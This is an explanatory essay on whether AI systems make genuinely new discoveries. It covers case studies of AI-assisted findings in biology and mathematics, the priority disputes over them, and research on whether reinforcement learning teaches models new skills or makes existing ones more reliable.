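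The team wanted to know how a family of mobile genetic elements, pieces of DNA that can move between bacteria, had spread to many species. Each element packs its DNA into a protein shell, which needs a tail to attach to a bacterium. The type of tail determines which species the element can enter. After about ten years of work, the team had found that the elements take tails from several kinds of bacteriophage (viruses that infect bacteria), so they can enter several species.

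The team asked the system the question before making this finding public. Live Science's *Google's AI 'co-scientist' cracked 10-year superbug problem in just 2 days* reports that two days later, the system's suggestions included the right answer. According to Horizons' *A new AI can generate correct hypotheses* (2025), the system received only the research question, an introduction and a list of references. The researchers had kept their results private because of a pending patent, so the system almost certainly had no access to them.

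However, the material the team supplied included their 2023 paper, which showed that these elements take phage tails to spread. At the time, the team thought an element could only take a tail from a phage infecting the same cell. They later discovered that it can also pick up tails floating outside cells. Penadés has said that "everything was already published, but in different bits".

The hypothesis was correct but not new, because the team already had it. The system had no access to the final result, but it did have a paper containing most of the decisive step. The remaining part was to drop an assumption about where the tails come from, which seems small in hindsight, although the specialists had needed further experiments to do it. The system may simply not have noticed the apparent limitation that had held them back.

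The comparison of ten years with two days is therefore misleading. The team spent much of the decade producing findings that the system received as input, and the system could not have saved them the years before 2023. The introduction may also have helped the system, since people who know an answer tend to mention the facts that lead to it.

One could measure how much the 2023 paper contributed by running the system again without it. The underlying model may also have learned the paper in training, so the fairest test would use a model trained before the paper came out. Maria Liakata, who studies language processing at Queen Mary University of London, told Horizons she wasn't surprised that an AI could create new knowledge by combining existing information, but she called Google's study "more of a showcase paper".

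### A CRISPR-like system in giant viruses

CRISPR, the basis of a widely used gene-editing method, first attracted attention as an odd pattern of repeated DNA in bacteria. On September 23, 2026, Anthropic announced that Claude had found a similar pattern beside the gene for a reverse transcriptase, an enzyme that copies RNA into DNA. Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026) says Claude did so "with only high-level direction from our scientists".

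*Autonomous AI agents discover reverse transcriptases with tandem repeat arrays* (Yoon, Athukoralage and colleagues) describes a survey of 1.9 billion clusters of related proteins. *Claude AI discovers CRISPR-like gene-editing system* (Goel, 2026) reports that about 950 agents worked for 21 hours and examined more than 200,000 known reverse transcriptases. The agents selected about 3,500 candidates and wrote detailed reports on the best 20. One agent, reading raw DNA, found a row of repeats, counted them, measured the gaps between them and searched the literature for an earlier description.

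Anthropic named the system ART. It occurs in jumbo phages, which are unusually large bacteriophages, and consists of the enzyme, a partner gene and an array of repeats, each about 200 DNA letters long. Diario TI's *Anthropic usa agentes de Claude para hallar un patrón biológico inédito* points out that a 2021 study in the *Journal of Virology* had already described the enzyme and a neighboring stretch of DNA that does not code for a protein. The new part was recognizing the repeats and connecting them with the partner gene.

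Days later Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a computational biologist at the University of Copenhagen, said that he and his colleagues had been studying the same systems for four years. "It is essentially the same finding," he told CNN, whose report Scripps News carried as *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy*. The team had not published its finding, but Mestre had given Claude drafts of his dissertation and of a manuscript about the systems.

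The New York Times examined Mestre's messages and figures, which seemed to show that Claude had been extensively involved in his research. Its article, reprinted in The Irish Times as *Did Anthropic's artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026), also reports that Anthropic's agents retrieved data from a 2022 experiment, which recorded viral RNA during a jumbo phage infection, to show that the repeats are active. Mestre's team had analyzed the same data a year earlier and told Claude about the results.

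Anthropic replied that it knew of no published work describing ART, that Claude was "not trained on any user transcripts", and that its molecular biology team had no access to those transcripts. If this is accurate, Mestre's drafts did not reach the agents through his conversations with Claude. Mestre says he cannot show that Anthropic took his work. He thinks it more plausible that people guided the search to a greater extent than "autonomous discovery" suggests.

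That suspicion has some grounds. The Irish Times reports that Anthropic's scientists gave the agents five example enzymes and did not publish their exact prompts. If one of the five came from a jumbo phage, it would have been a substantial hint. Ilya Finkelstein, a molecular biologist at the University of Texas at Austin, notes that four of the paper's six authors are senior molecular biologists. Other specialists also knew of Mestre's work. Seth Shipman, a bioengineer at the Gladstone Institutes, said they had been talking with Mestre about these systems for years.

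The pattern appears to be real, since the array is highly active during infection and produces separate short RNAs. Its function is still unknown, so it is too early to say whether it resembles CRISPR in more than appearance. If Mestre's drafts contain what he describes, ART was already known to his team. The drafts would also include the decisive step, because he says his team had linked the repeats and the partner protein to the enzyme more than a year earlier. The main open question is whether the agents had any access to that step.

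A 2023 patent filing makes it harder to tell how original the agents' finding was. ReNegade Therapeutics, a company for which Mestre had briefly consulted, applied for a patent on a number of reverse transcriptases, including the ones he had found. Patent applications usually become public after 18 months, so the agents may have read this one or been trained on it. They could probably have learned from it which enzymes were interesting, but not about the repeats, which Mestre seems to have recognized later.

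### The Navier–Stokes dispute

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. The Millennium Prize problem is whether a smooth flow can "blow up", meaning that its speed becomes infinite in a finite time. Under the official statement of the problem, the blowup may occur while a smooth outside force pushes on the fluid. In September 2026, OpenAI's agents proved that a blowup of this kind can occur.

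Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, had been working in the same direction for most of a year with Anthropic's Levent Alpöge. It was a personal collaboration, in which they used Claude and also Codex, OpenAI's programming tool. Buckmaster's account and OpenAI's own post, which Willison (2026), in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem*, quotes at length, largely agree on the dates:

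- On August 15, Buckmaster and Alpöge obtained a blowup with a smooth force for the Euler equations, which describe a fluid without internal friction. They verified it in Lean a week later.
- On September 1, OpenAI heard rumors that two Millennium Prize problems had been solved, and set its internal model to work on all the open ones.
- On September 3, Buckmaster wrote to a mathematician at OpenAI to say that he and Alpöge had results in the area and would soon post them.
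- On September 5, after 88 hours, OpenAI's agents reached their proof. Checking it in Lean took another 17 hours.
- On September 6, OpenAI told Buckmaster about the proof in two calls.

An 88-hour run that ended on September 5 must have started on September 1 or 2, so Buckmaster's email did not trigger it. But Alpöge had heard that news of their progress had already reached OpenAI. According to Buckmaster, OpenAI eventually agreed that it had sent the first prompt after that. The two sides disagree about whether OpenAI received anything more than a rumor.

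Buckmaster says the word "forced" was a red flag, because almost nobody else he knew of was attacking the problem that way. He does not think a model would find that approach within days if given only the problem statement. He was first told that the model had received only that statement, with very little human input. He learned during the calls that a whole team had been involved, and that the team had started with the unforced problem and tried the model on easier problems first, including Euler.

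Sébastien Bubeck, who leads mathematical research at OpenAI, took part in the calls. Buckmaster says that Bubeck wanted Alpöge left off any joint paper and asked him why he would ruin his career by going public. C5N's *Un matemático acusó a OpenAI de usar su trabajo* reports that Bubeck apologized for those words and denied intending a threat. Bubeck said that it had seemed inappropriate for an Anthropic employee to be an author of OpenAI's work. Buckmaster ends his statement by saying that he is not accusing anyone.

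OpenAI says that its researchers and agents did not see the pair's work by any route before its release, and did not access specific user data. According to OhmyNews' *오픈AI 난제 풀이 두고 '데이터 무단 학습' 의혹*, OpenAI's post also said that de-identified data from the pair's use of its products was unlikely to have helped improve its models, but that the company could not rule this out. Such data has had personal details removed but may still contain the mathematics. The Indian Express' *Navier-Stokes problem* points out that denying access to particular users' data is a narrower claim than denying that such data was used in training.

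Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?* reports a more specific denial from OpenAI, which says that Buckmaster's prompts to Codex in the preceding two months could not have influenced the model. That period includes the August 15 breakthrough. If OpenAI is right, the model could not have learned the finished Euler argument from those sessions, but it might still have learned from drafts the pair entered earlier in the year.

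OpenAI's result is correct and was new to the world. Buckmaster and Alpöge had solved the Euler problem and believed they could handle a version of Navier–Stokes with weaker friction, but they did not claim a result for the full equations. This distinguishes OpenAI's result from the other two, which their human discoverers already had.

The decisive step is harder to attribute. Buckmaster credits the basic idea to Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, who had spent several years constructing blowups with rough forces. Their work was available to any mathematician or model. The pair's advance was to move from rough forces to smooth ones, and OpenAI's agents needed a smooth force too. But the official problem explicitly allows a smooth force, so a system working through all the permitted versions could have tried one without a tip. A close comparison of the two proofs would help, especially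 if it found shared constructions that the published work does not suggest.

On November 20, Buckmaster and Alpöge released a heavily AI-assisted proof of blowup for the Navier–Stokes equations with no outside force, which Terence Tao discussed that month. With Matei Coiculescu, they did the same for the Euler equations. The new Navier–Stokes result is stronger than the one from September, because a force of zero is also a smooth force. It shows that the pair and their tools could go beyond what OpenAI had proved, though by then they could read OpenAI's proof. It doesn't show where OpenAI's proof came from.

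### Which records would settle the questions

A Lean file or a laboratory experiment can show that a result is correct, but not that it is new. Establishing novelty requires a literature audit, as with the Erdős problems, and a search for unpublished work. Dated drafts, laboratory notebooks and patent filings help with that search because they show who had a result and when.

A Mastodon post by theHigherGeometer (2026) quotes a mathematician whose unfinished draft, dated January 14, 2025, went online two days later without the mathematician's knowledge. The mathematician understood that it had become input for AI models 18 months after that. The dates show that the draft existed and that anyone could have copied it, but only a developer's records could confirm that a particular model learned from it.

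The most useful record for determining whether a model had access to earlier researchers' idea is the cutoff date for each stage of its training data. If the researchers wrote down their idea after the last of those dates, the model can't have learned it in training. Account settings also matter because, by default, OpenAI trains on content from individual accounts unless the user opts out, but not on content from business accounts, according to Clubic's *OpenAI accusé d’avoir doublé des chercheurs sur un problème mathématique hors norme*.

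De-identification makes it harder to trace one person's sessions, but a developer could still search the training data for unusual formulas or phrases from a dated draft, although the search might miss a paraphrase. Outsiders cannot run this search. *OpenAI says AI solved a $1 million math problem* (Popular AI, 2026) found no evidence proving that the pair's private work had trained OpenAI's model, but outsiders would not expect to find any without the training data. The mathematician Andreas Thom asked OpenAI whether his private ChatGPT conversations had informed an earlier result. An OpenAI researcher told him that this "did not happen", but Thom said the answer left open whether the conversations had been used in training.

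Search logs would show what a system looked up during the work. For ART, they would show whether the agent found the 2021 study or the patent filing and, if so, whether that was before or after it noticed the repeats.

Full prompts, including those from failed runs, would show how much people steered the model. In the Navier–Stokes case, the most informative prompts would be those from around the time the team switched from the unforced problem to the forced one. If an agent proposed the switch after its other attempts had failed, there would be much less reason to suspect a tip than if a person had put it in a prompt.

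Transcripts of a model's work help locate the decisive step. Yoon and colleagues use them to argue that Claude found ART by examining the DNA directly, and they trace this to signals inside the model that respond to repeated DNA. This is good evidence that nobody had pointed out the repeats to Claude in that session, but weaker evidence that it hadn't learned about them in training. A model can use something it has learned without giving any sign of the source, as GPT-5 apparently did with Noga Alon's proof.

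Without such records, people rely on resemblance, which is weaker evidence of access when independent work was likely to produce it too. Suppose there is a 5% chance that a system had access to a rival's draft, and that with access it would certainly have used the same dataset. If 25% of independent searches would also have chosen that dataset, the match raises the chance of access to about 17%. If only 1% would have, the chance rises to about 84%. The overlap that struck Mestre is therefore not very surprising if only a few public datasets record RNA from a jumbo phage infection. He concedes that coincidences happen and that people in his field do much the same things.

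### Why a rediscovery still shows ability

Whether a result is new depends partly on other people's work, but the ability of the system that found it does not. If the records showed that Anthropic's agents had no access to Mestre's work and no hints from people who knew of it, ART would still not be new to the world, even though the agents would have done everything needed to discover it. The same search would have produced a new result if nobody in Copenhagen had studied jumbo phages.

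How much ability a rediscovery shows depends on how hard the remaining work was. Anthropic estimates that this kind of analysis would take an experienced scientist weeks to months, so for a well-staffed laboratory the search may have been mainly a cost saving. Finkelstein describes AI as good at finding needles in haystacks and at following many unproductive paths quickly. But the agents had to decide for themselves what counted as odd, whereas an ordinary search program is given a list of features to look for.

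Rediscoveries are also easier to judge than new hypotheses, at least in biology. Penadés's team could recognize the right answer immediately because it had already done the experiments. If the co-scientist had proposed an untested hypothesis, the team would have needed new experiments to find out whether it was true.

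## Reinforcement learning: new skills or more reliable old ones

If a system finds something by itself, it must have gained the ability at some stage of its training. After training a base model, developers usually use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and training adjusts its parameters according to how well it did. Models score far higher in mathematics and programming after this stage, but researchers disagree about whether it teaches new skills or makes a model more reliable at things the base model could already do occasionally.

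If reinforcement learning only makes a model more reliable, it just saves money, because someone could have got the same answers by asking the base model many times. Cunningham's argument that training on automatic checks has no ceiling also depends on whether reinforcement learning adds new skills, because a model that can't go beyond its base model is limited by what the base model learned from text.

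### Training on answers a program can check

Developers trained early chatbots on human ratings by building a second model that predicted which answers people would prefer, then using its predictions as rewards. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that many reasoning tasks don't need this second model, because a program can check whether an answer is correct or whether code passes its tests. Rewards based on such checks are one reason reinforcement learning became central to reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek-R1.

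In one common method, called GRPO, the model writes several answers to the same question, and a program gives each correct answer a reward of 1 and each wrong answer 0. Each answer's score is its reward minus the group's average reward, divided by the group's standard deviation. If two of eight answers are correct, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each correct answer scores about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. Training then makes the correct answers more likely and the wrong ones less likely, in proportion to these scores.

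The model never sees a solution that someone else wrote. If all eight answers are wrong, every reward equals the average, every score is zero and the model learns nothing from the question. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) points out that the problems that most need a new way of reasoning therefore provide no signal. A reward for the final answer also doesn't show which steps were good. Pan, Liang and Lin (2026), in *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning*, attribute this difficulty to the only reward coming at the end.

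### Counting successes over many attempts

Researchers test whether a base model could already solve a problem by letting it try many times. Pass@k is the share of problems that the model solves at least once in k attempts. If each attempt at a problem is independent and succeeds with probability p, the model's chance of solving it within k attempts is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ.

Making exactly k attempts gives a noisy estimate, so researchers make a larger number, n, and count the correct ones, c. They then calculate

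pass@k = 1 − C(n−c, k)/C(n, k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things from n. The fraction is the chance that k attempts picked at random from the n are all wrong. For example, suppose two of ten attempts are correct. There are 120 ways to pick three attempts, and 56 of them include no correct one, so pass@3 is 1 − 56/120, or about 53%. The score for a benchmark is the average over its problems.

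Suppose a base model has a 1% chance of solving a problem on each attempt, and training raises that to 50%. The model then needs an average of two attempts per success instead of 100. But the base model already had about a 92% chance of solving the problem at least once in 256 attempts, so training may only have made an existing ability more reliable.

This assumes that the user can recognize the right answer. The base model's 256 attempts would include two or three correct answers and more than 250 wrong ones. A mathematician with a proof checker could pick out the correct ones automatically, but a person asking about a rash could not. The trained model gives that person something they could not have got from the base model, however many times they sampled it.

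### The base model as a ceiling

*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) makes the best-known case for a ceiling. It compares base and RL-trained versions of Qwen2.5 (7, 14 and 32 billion parameters) and LLaMA 3.1 (8 billion) on six mathematics benchmarks, ranging from school word problems (GSM8K) to a difficult 2024 competition (AIME24). It also covers programming and questions about images.

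With one attempt per problem, the trained models did better than the base models. As the number of attempts rose into the tens or hundreds, the base models caught up and then overtook them. On the Minerva benchmark, the 32-billion-parameter base model solved about 9% more problems than the trained version with 128 attempts per problem. Results were similar on programming and image questions.

In a separate experiment, they followed a 7-billion-parameter model through training on 2,000 competition-style problems:

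| Training steps | Practice problems, pass@1 | Practice problems, pass@256 | New problems, pass@1 | New problems, pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9% | 67.2% | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 26.1% | 66.3% | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 33.6% | 65.3% | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 42.5% | 64.3% | 28.3% | 63.9% |

Most of the single-attempt gain on new problems came in the first 150 steps. The next 300 steps added only about three points, while pass@256 fell by more than four.

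*When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) calls this loss "pass@k inversion" and locates it in problems that the base model seldom solves in one attempt but can solve in many. It argues that training commits the model too firmly to one approach. If a problem needs an unusual method that the base model tries 2% of the time, training that favors the usual method can eliminate the unusual one. Yue and colleagues tested a related explanation by making the trained model's output as varied as the base model's, which helped slightly, but the trained model still fell behind the base model.

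The evidence that training didn't enable models to solve additional problems is stronger than the evidence that it made them unable to solve some they could solve before. Yue and colleagues compared six training algorithms. Three matched or slightly beat the base model's pass@256 on the new problems, and all six did on the MATH500 benchmark, but none beat it by more than 1.2 points.

In the same study, the trained 7-billion-parameter model solved 19 of the 30 AIME24 problems at least once, all of them among the 23 that the base model solved.

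Yue and colleagues also used perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts a text. It is the exponential of the average negative log-probability per token, so lower values mean the text is more predictable. The researchers had the base and trained models write 16 answers to each of two AIME24 problems, then measured the perplexity of the answers under the base model. The trained model's answers had about the same perplexity as the more predictable of the base model's own answers, so they concluded that the base model could already have produced them.

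This test doesn't support that strong a conclusion, even apart from its small size. Perplexity is an average, so one decisive but improbable step may barely change it. In a 1,000-token answer, a single token to which the base model gives a probability of one in a million raises the perplexity by only about 1.4%. The answer's perplexity would look ordinary, even though the base model would almost never write that answer. The comparison of solved problems is better evidence because it counts what the base model produced.

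Reinforcement learning has found new strategies in games such as Go, so a limit on what it can teach language models needs an explanation. Yue and colleagues point to the enormous number of possible texts. A program that learns Go can start from random moves, but a language model that wrote random tokens would never get a reward. Training has to start from what the base model tends to write, and answers far from that are usually nonsense. They suggest that better exploration and longer interaction with an environment might overcome this limit.

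Distillation avoids the problem by training a model on solutions written by a stronger model. Yue and colleagues compared Qwen2.5-Math-7B with a version distilled from DeepSeek-R1, and the distilled version scored well above the original at every k they tested. The student had learned ways of reasoning that it rarely or never produced before, but the teacher already had them. The result doesn't show where the teacher got them, because DeepSeek-R1 had both a much larger base model and its own reinforcement learning.

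### How much of the gain is formatting

A trained model may score higher partly because it puts its answer where the grading program looks for it. Du, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*, examined this in a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model. They graded each answer both strictly, requiring the right result in the right format, and leniently, requiring only the right result. Brief reinforcement learning raised strict accuracy from 5% to 17.5% and use of the required format from 9% to 53%, but lenient accuracy changed much less.

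The researchers then looked for patterns of activity inside the model that training had strengthened. Most were linked to arithmetic symbols, line breaks and the start of new steps. When they added these patterns to the untrained model's activity, its strict accuracy rose to 19.2%, about the same as after training, so the short training had mostly elicited an existing ability.

In another test, a mathematics version of the model got 29 school word problems wrong before training and right afterward. The base model solved each of them at least once in 64 attempts, but it was already right in 23.5% of single attempts, so these problems were never far out of its reach. The result shows that a "newly solved" benchmark problem can be one the model could already solve some of the time, but it reveals little about the hardest problems that training can bring within reach.

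Another 2,000 steps of training had a larger effect, raising lenient accuracy from 30% to 41%, which better formatting can't explain. Du and colleagues describe this as a modest but real gain in reasoning. It may still be a gain in reliability, since lenient accuracy counts single attempts and the earlier model might have reached the same answers with more tries.

### Puzzles the starting model never solved

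A clearer test of a ceiling starts with problems that a model fails every time. *RL Grokking Recipe* (Sun, Cao and colleagues, 2025) bases its problems on Manufactoria, a 2010 browser game in which players build factories that sort robots by the colored tape they carry. The researchers invented a text language for describing the factories and wrote new kinds of puzzles, so the model could not have seen the solutions. In one family of puzzles, the factory has to accept robots whose tape contains a given pattern, such as green, green, red, blue, blue.

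The starting model, a version of Qwen3 with 4 billion parameters, solved none of the 100 test puzzles in 128 attempts each. Ordinary reinforcement learning failed because there were no complete solutions to reward. The researchers first gave partial credit for each test case that a factory handled correctly. This soon stopped helping, but it had improved the model enough to produce an occasional complete solution. They then rewarded only complete solutions. The success rate stayed below 1% for about 450 steps, then rose abruptly. The final model solved 100% of the test puzzles.

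The starting model had failed 12,800 times in a row, so its average success rate was probably below about 1 in 4,000. That is too low for a few hundred attempts to reliably produce a solution. The result is strong evidence against a general rule that reinforcement learning can't take a model beyond its starting point. The researchers gave the model extra information through partial credit, but they never showed it a solution.

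The method didn't work on a harder family of puzzles, where partial credit rose slightly but complete solutions stayed at zero. Practice on easier pattern-matching puzzles could replace partial credit in preparing the model for the target family, but practice on equally difficult puzzles that treated colors as binary digits could not.

Sun and colleagues also trained the model to write programs that simulate bouncing balls. Afterward, it solved 60% to 70% of problems that combined features it had practiced separately, such as a moving container and gravity, up from almost none. It still failed nearly every problem that needed a different kind of solution, such as recognizing starting positions from which the motion repeats perfectly.

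### Combining separate skills

The bouncing-ball results suggest that reinforcement learning is good at combining skills a model already has. *Atomic Skills are the Prerequisite* (Cheng, Yin and colleagues, 2025) tested this with invented biographies, whose facts the model could not have known beforehand. Some questions required the model to remember facts from training, some to read new facts in the prompt, and some to do both. In a question that required both, the prompt might name a magazine's new chief editor and ask for the occupation of her business partner, which the model had to remember.

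One version of a small Qwen model learned from worked examples to recall facts and to read the prompt, as separate skills. It then trained with reinforcement learning on questions that required both. Even at 512 attempts, its pass@k stayed well above its level before reinforcement learning. The average position of its first mistake moved from 18% to 72% of the way through the reasoning. That mistake was usually in reading the prompt before reinforcement learning and in recalling a fact afterward.

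Another version had learned from worked examples of the combined questions. Reinforcement learning improved its results on single attempts, but the same model without reinforcement learning caught up by about 32 attempts. Cheng and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning creates new combinations only when a model has the component skills, and otherwise only amplifies what it can already do. This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of missing skills very well, because the second version had also practiced the combined task and so had less left to gain. A better control is their test of models that had learned only one of the two skills. Those models improved much less than the model that had learned both.

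*How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* (Park, Kaur and Arora, 2025) used Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. For instance, 4, 3, 2 and 2 can make 16 as 2 × 2 × 3 + 4. A 1.5-billion-parameter model was trained with reinforcement learning on puzzles with three or four numbers. With up to 32 attempts per puzzle, it then solved 68% of puzzles with five numbers and 41% of those with six.

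The researchers also removed every puzzle built on the form A/B + C, including longer versions, from training. The model still learned to solve them. Before training, it could write expressions of this form but very rarely did so for the puzzles that needed them, so it seems to have learned when to use a form it already knew.

Some forms remained hard, such as A/(B − C/D), where the model has to start dividing A before it has worked out the divisor. The smallest model was right 61% of the time when it divided one number by an expression containing the other three, compared with 77% when it divided a three-number expression by one number. Park and colleagues consider pass@k too coarse to show such differences, and say their results are compatible with either side of the debate.

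Searching for information also involves joining steps, because a second query may depend on what the first one found. In *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026) tested a 7-billion-parameter model before and after reinforcement learning, giving each version 64 attempts at each question and up to five rounds of searching per attempt. Of 100 questions that needed successive searches, the starting model solved 77 at least once and the trained model 81. Both solved 84 of 100 mathematics problems, which were not part of the training.

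Zhai and colleagues present this as proof that reinforcement learning extends what agents can do, but the numbers are small for such a claim. The trained model gained five of the search questions and lost one, and chance would produce a split at least that favorable about 11% of the time. Even in mathematics, where little had changed overall, it gained three problems and lost three. Adding another 100 questions that needed two independent searches strengthens the case. The combined total is ten gained and two lost, which chance would match or exceed about 2% of the time. The training probably did help, but the effect is far smaller than in the factory puzzles.

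### What the model needs before training

In *Primitives and Paths*, Qu (2026) argues that these studies disagree because their models started from different positions. Before training, Qu measures how often the model already produces a complete solution and whether it can carry out each step separately. If it can do both, reinforcement learning amplifies existing solutions. If it knows the steps but rarely joins them, it has to learn to combine them. If it lacks some of the steps, it probably needs other training first.

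Qu tested this with two operations on five-digit strings. One moves the first digit to the end, and the other adds three to the first digit, dropping any carry. Moving the first digit of 48213 gives 82134, and adding three then gives 12134. Each problem required two to four operations, including both kinds. Three small models learned the operations separately until they were almost perfect at each. Some copies also saw 100 or 300 worked examples that mixed the two. All the copies then received the same reinforcement learning.

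| Model | Mixed examples | Pass@1, before and after | Pass@64, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0 | 0%, 0% | 0%, 0% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 100 | 6%, 45% | 18%, 48% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 300 | 75%, 99% | 89%, 100% |
| Gemma-3-1B | 0 | 0%, 48% | 0%, 50% |
| Gemma-3-1B | 100 | 55%, 98% | 63%, 99% |
| Gemma-3-1B | 300 | 96%, 99% | 99%, 100% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0 | 0%, 0% | 0%, 0% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 100 | 5%, 31% | 7%, 32% |
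| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 300 | 19%, 87% | 53%, 97% |

Two of the three models learned nothing without mixed examples, so knowing the steps was evidently not enough. A hundred examples made complete solutions common enough for reinforcement learning to work. Reinforcement learning then raised pass@64 as well as pass@1, so it did more than reduce the number of attempts needed for problems the models could already solve.

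The model didn't have to master each step separately, either. Copies that had learned only the first operation also improved after seeing 300 mixed examples, although they still failed at the second operation alone. The best predictor of improvement in this experiment was whether the model ever produced a complete solution during training. This fits the factory puzzles, where partial credit mattered because it led to the first complete solutions.

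### How far to trust pass@k

Gemma's success without mixed examples shows that a score of zero can be misleading. Gemma had solved none of the 150 test problems in 64 attempts each. But Qu found that it had solved six of the 2,000 training problems at least once, also in 64 attempts each, which suggests a success rate of roughly 1 in 20,000 per attempt. At that rate, 9,600 attempts at the test problems would produce no successes more than half the time. For a single problem, 128 failures in a row are compatible with a true success rate of about 2%.

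Lucky guesses cause the opposite error. *Beyond Pass@k* (Dragoi, Pintilie and colleagues, 2025) tested a model on probability problems whose answers took only 30 different values. With 8,192 attempts, the starting model got every problem right at least once, but random guessing among the 30 values would have about a 99% chance of hitting the right one in just 128 attempts. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses, the number of attempts Yue and colleagues allowed on AIME24, would include the right answer about 64% of the time.

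Yue and colleagues anticipated this objection and read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest problems the base model had solved. On GSM8K, 24 of 25 such problems had at least one sound solution, and on AIME24 five of six did, excluding one unclear case. They had first removed AIME24 problems that a model could guess without reasoning, and the curves still crossed. The programming results are also hard to explain by luck, since a random program seldom passes a full set of tests. Guessing therefore probably inflates the base models' scores without explaining the whole pattern.

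Contamination is harder to exclude. Dragoi and colleagues warn that parts of popular mathematics benchmarks may be in the models' training text. If so, some of a base model's rare successes could be memorized from published solutions, and its high pass@k would overstate how well it reasons.

They propose a stricter measure, the share of problems that a model solves in at least a given fraction of attempts. On a set of unfamiliar mathematics problems, the base model solved 15% of problems in at least one-fifth of attempts, but only 1% in at least four-fifths. The best trained model solved 34% and 23% at the same thresholds. The base model's advantage disappears under this measure, but partly by definition, because the measure excludes the rare successes that the ceiling argument relies on.

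*Transformation-Augmented GRPO for Enhancing Exploration in Reasoning of Large Language Models* (2026) recommends keeping k, the number of attempts per problem, between 2 and 32 to limit guessing. This limit also makes rare abilities easy to miss. A model with a 1% chance of solving a problem on each attempt would solve it within 32 attempts only about 28% of the time.

No value of k marks a natural boundary. A language model gives every possible text some probability, so with unlimited attempts it would eventually write any proof or program. (Testers often choose settings that exclude the least likely tokens, which can make some texts impossible.) If any probability above zero counted as "already able", no training could teach a model anything. The useful question is what a model can do within a realistic number of attempts. On the factory puzzles, training probably cut the attempts needed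 per solution from more than 4,000 to about one. For a user who would make at most 100 attempts, solving these puzzles is a new capability, even if the starting model could have solved them eventually.

### From small open models to frontier systems

All these experiments used models with at most 32 billion parameters, and most used 7 billion or fewer. Researchers need the base model to compare with the trained one, and outsiders can't sample the base models behind systems such as GPT-6 Astra. Developers also train their leading models for much longer than these experiments did, on more varied tasks and with tools. Yue and colleagues leave open whether a model trained for longer would overtake its base model, and Qu makes no claim about larger models.

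The mechanism should carry over to larger models better than the measured results. A large model also learns nothing from a question if every attempt gets the same reward. But a stronger base model will solve more problems at least occasionally and has more skills to combine, so reinforcement learning can probably teach it more. A limit found in a 7-billion-parameter model after a few hundred training steps is therefore weak evidence about a frontier system.

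AI systems solved open mathematical problems in 2026, which shows that trained models can produce results that no text contained. To find out which stage of training made this possible, a developer would still have to give the base model the same problems, tools and computing budget, and count how many it solves.

For long tasks, the difference between reliability and new skill may not matter much. Suppose a proof takes 100 steps, and one wrong step ruins it. A model that gets each step right 90% of the time will complete about one proof in 38,000. If training raises the rate to 99%, it will complete more than one in three. The trained model has learned no new kind of step, yet it can finish proofs that the base model would almost never finish. Real models can correct some of their mistakes, so the contrast is less extreme, but small gains in reliability still add up over a long task.

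## Measuring progress by what gets done and at what cost

Someone who needs a finished proof wants to know whether the model can produce it and what it will cost. They may not care whether training gave the model a new skill or made an old one more reliable. Economists sometimes measure technologies this way, by tracking the service people receive and the price they pay for it. For language models, this method can measure cost savings and newly possible tasks in the same units.

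### The price of light

The standard example is the economist William Nordhaus's 1990s history of lighting. Nordhaus tracked the price of light itself, measured in lumen-hours (a lumen is a unit of light output), rather than the prices of the things people buy to produce it, such as candles, lamp oil and electricity, which ordinary price statistics track. An old 100-watt bulb gives a thousand lumen-hours in about 40 minutes. In the United States, that much light cost about 40 cents in 1800 and about a tenth of a cent in 1992. The working time needed to buy it fell from more than five hours to less than a second. A conventional index of fuel and lamp prices rose over the same period, because it missed most of the gain from switching to better light sources.

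Measuring progress in language models requires a unit like Nordhaus's lumen-hour, such as one tax question answered correctly or one program that passes its tests. Tokens, like candles, are used to produce the result, so a new model may cost less per token than its predecessor and still cost more per finished task because it writes many more tokens. Quality is also harder to hold fixed than it was for Nordhaus. A lumen-hour is much the same from a candle or a bulb, but two answers to a legal question can differ in ways that a test misses.

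### What a new good is worth

A price index cannot measure the price change for a task that nobody paid for before, because there is no earlier price to compare. In 1940 the economist John Hicks suggested treating a missing good as if it had been on sale at a price just high enough that nobody bought it. Its arrival then counts as a fall from that price to the actual one. In the 1990s Jerry Hausman applied the idea to a new flavor of breakfast cereal and estimated that sales would stop at about twice the shop price. Such estimates depend heavily on assumptions, because nobody observes sales near that price.

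Suppose a university department pays $10 to have a document summarized and buys 100 summaries a year. A model lowers the price to $4, and the department now buys 120. It saves $6 on each of the first 100, or $600. The 20 extra summaries are worth between $4 and $10 each to the department, so after paying $4 it gains an average of about $3 on each, or about $60 in all. The total gain is about $660.

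The department would also like some small custom programs. A contractor charges $6,000 for each, and the department would pay at most $500 for the most useful one, so it has never bought any. With a model, each program costs $100, and the department buys eight. If the programs' values to the department are spread evenly between $100 and $500, the average gain is $200 and the total gain is $1,600.

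The summaries are a cost saving and the programs are new to the user, but both gains are now measured in dollars. The example also shows why comparisons with a professional's fee can mislead. The price of a program fell 60-fold, from $6,000 to $100, but the department gained only from the last $400 of that fall, because it would not have bought a program for more than $500. A result that is new to the world has no contractor's price, but a buyer still has a limit to what they would pay for it.

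### How METR measures time horizons

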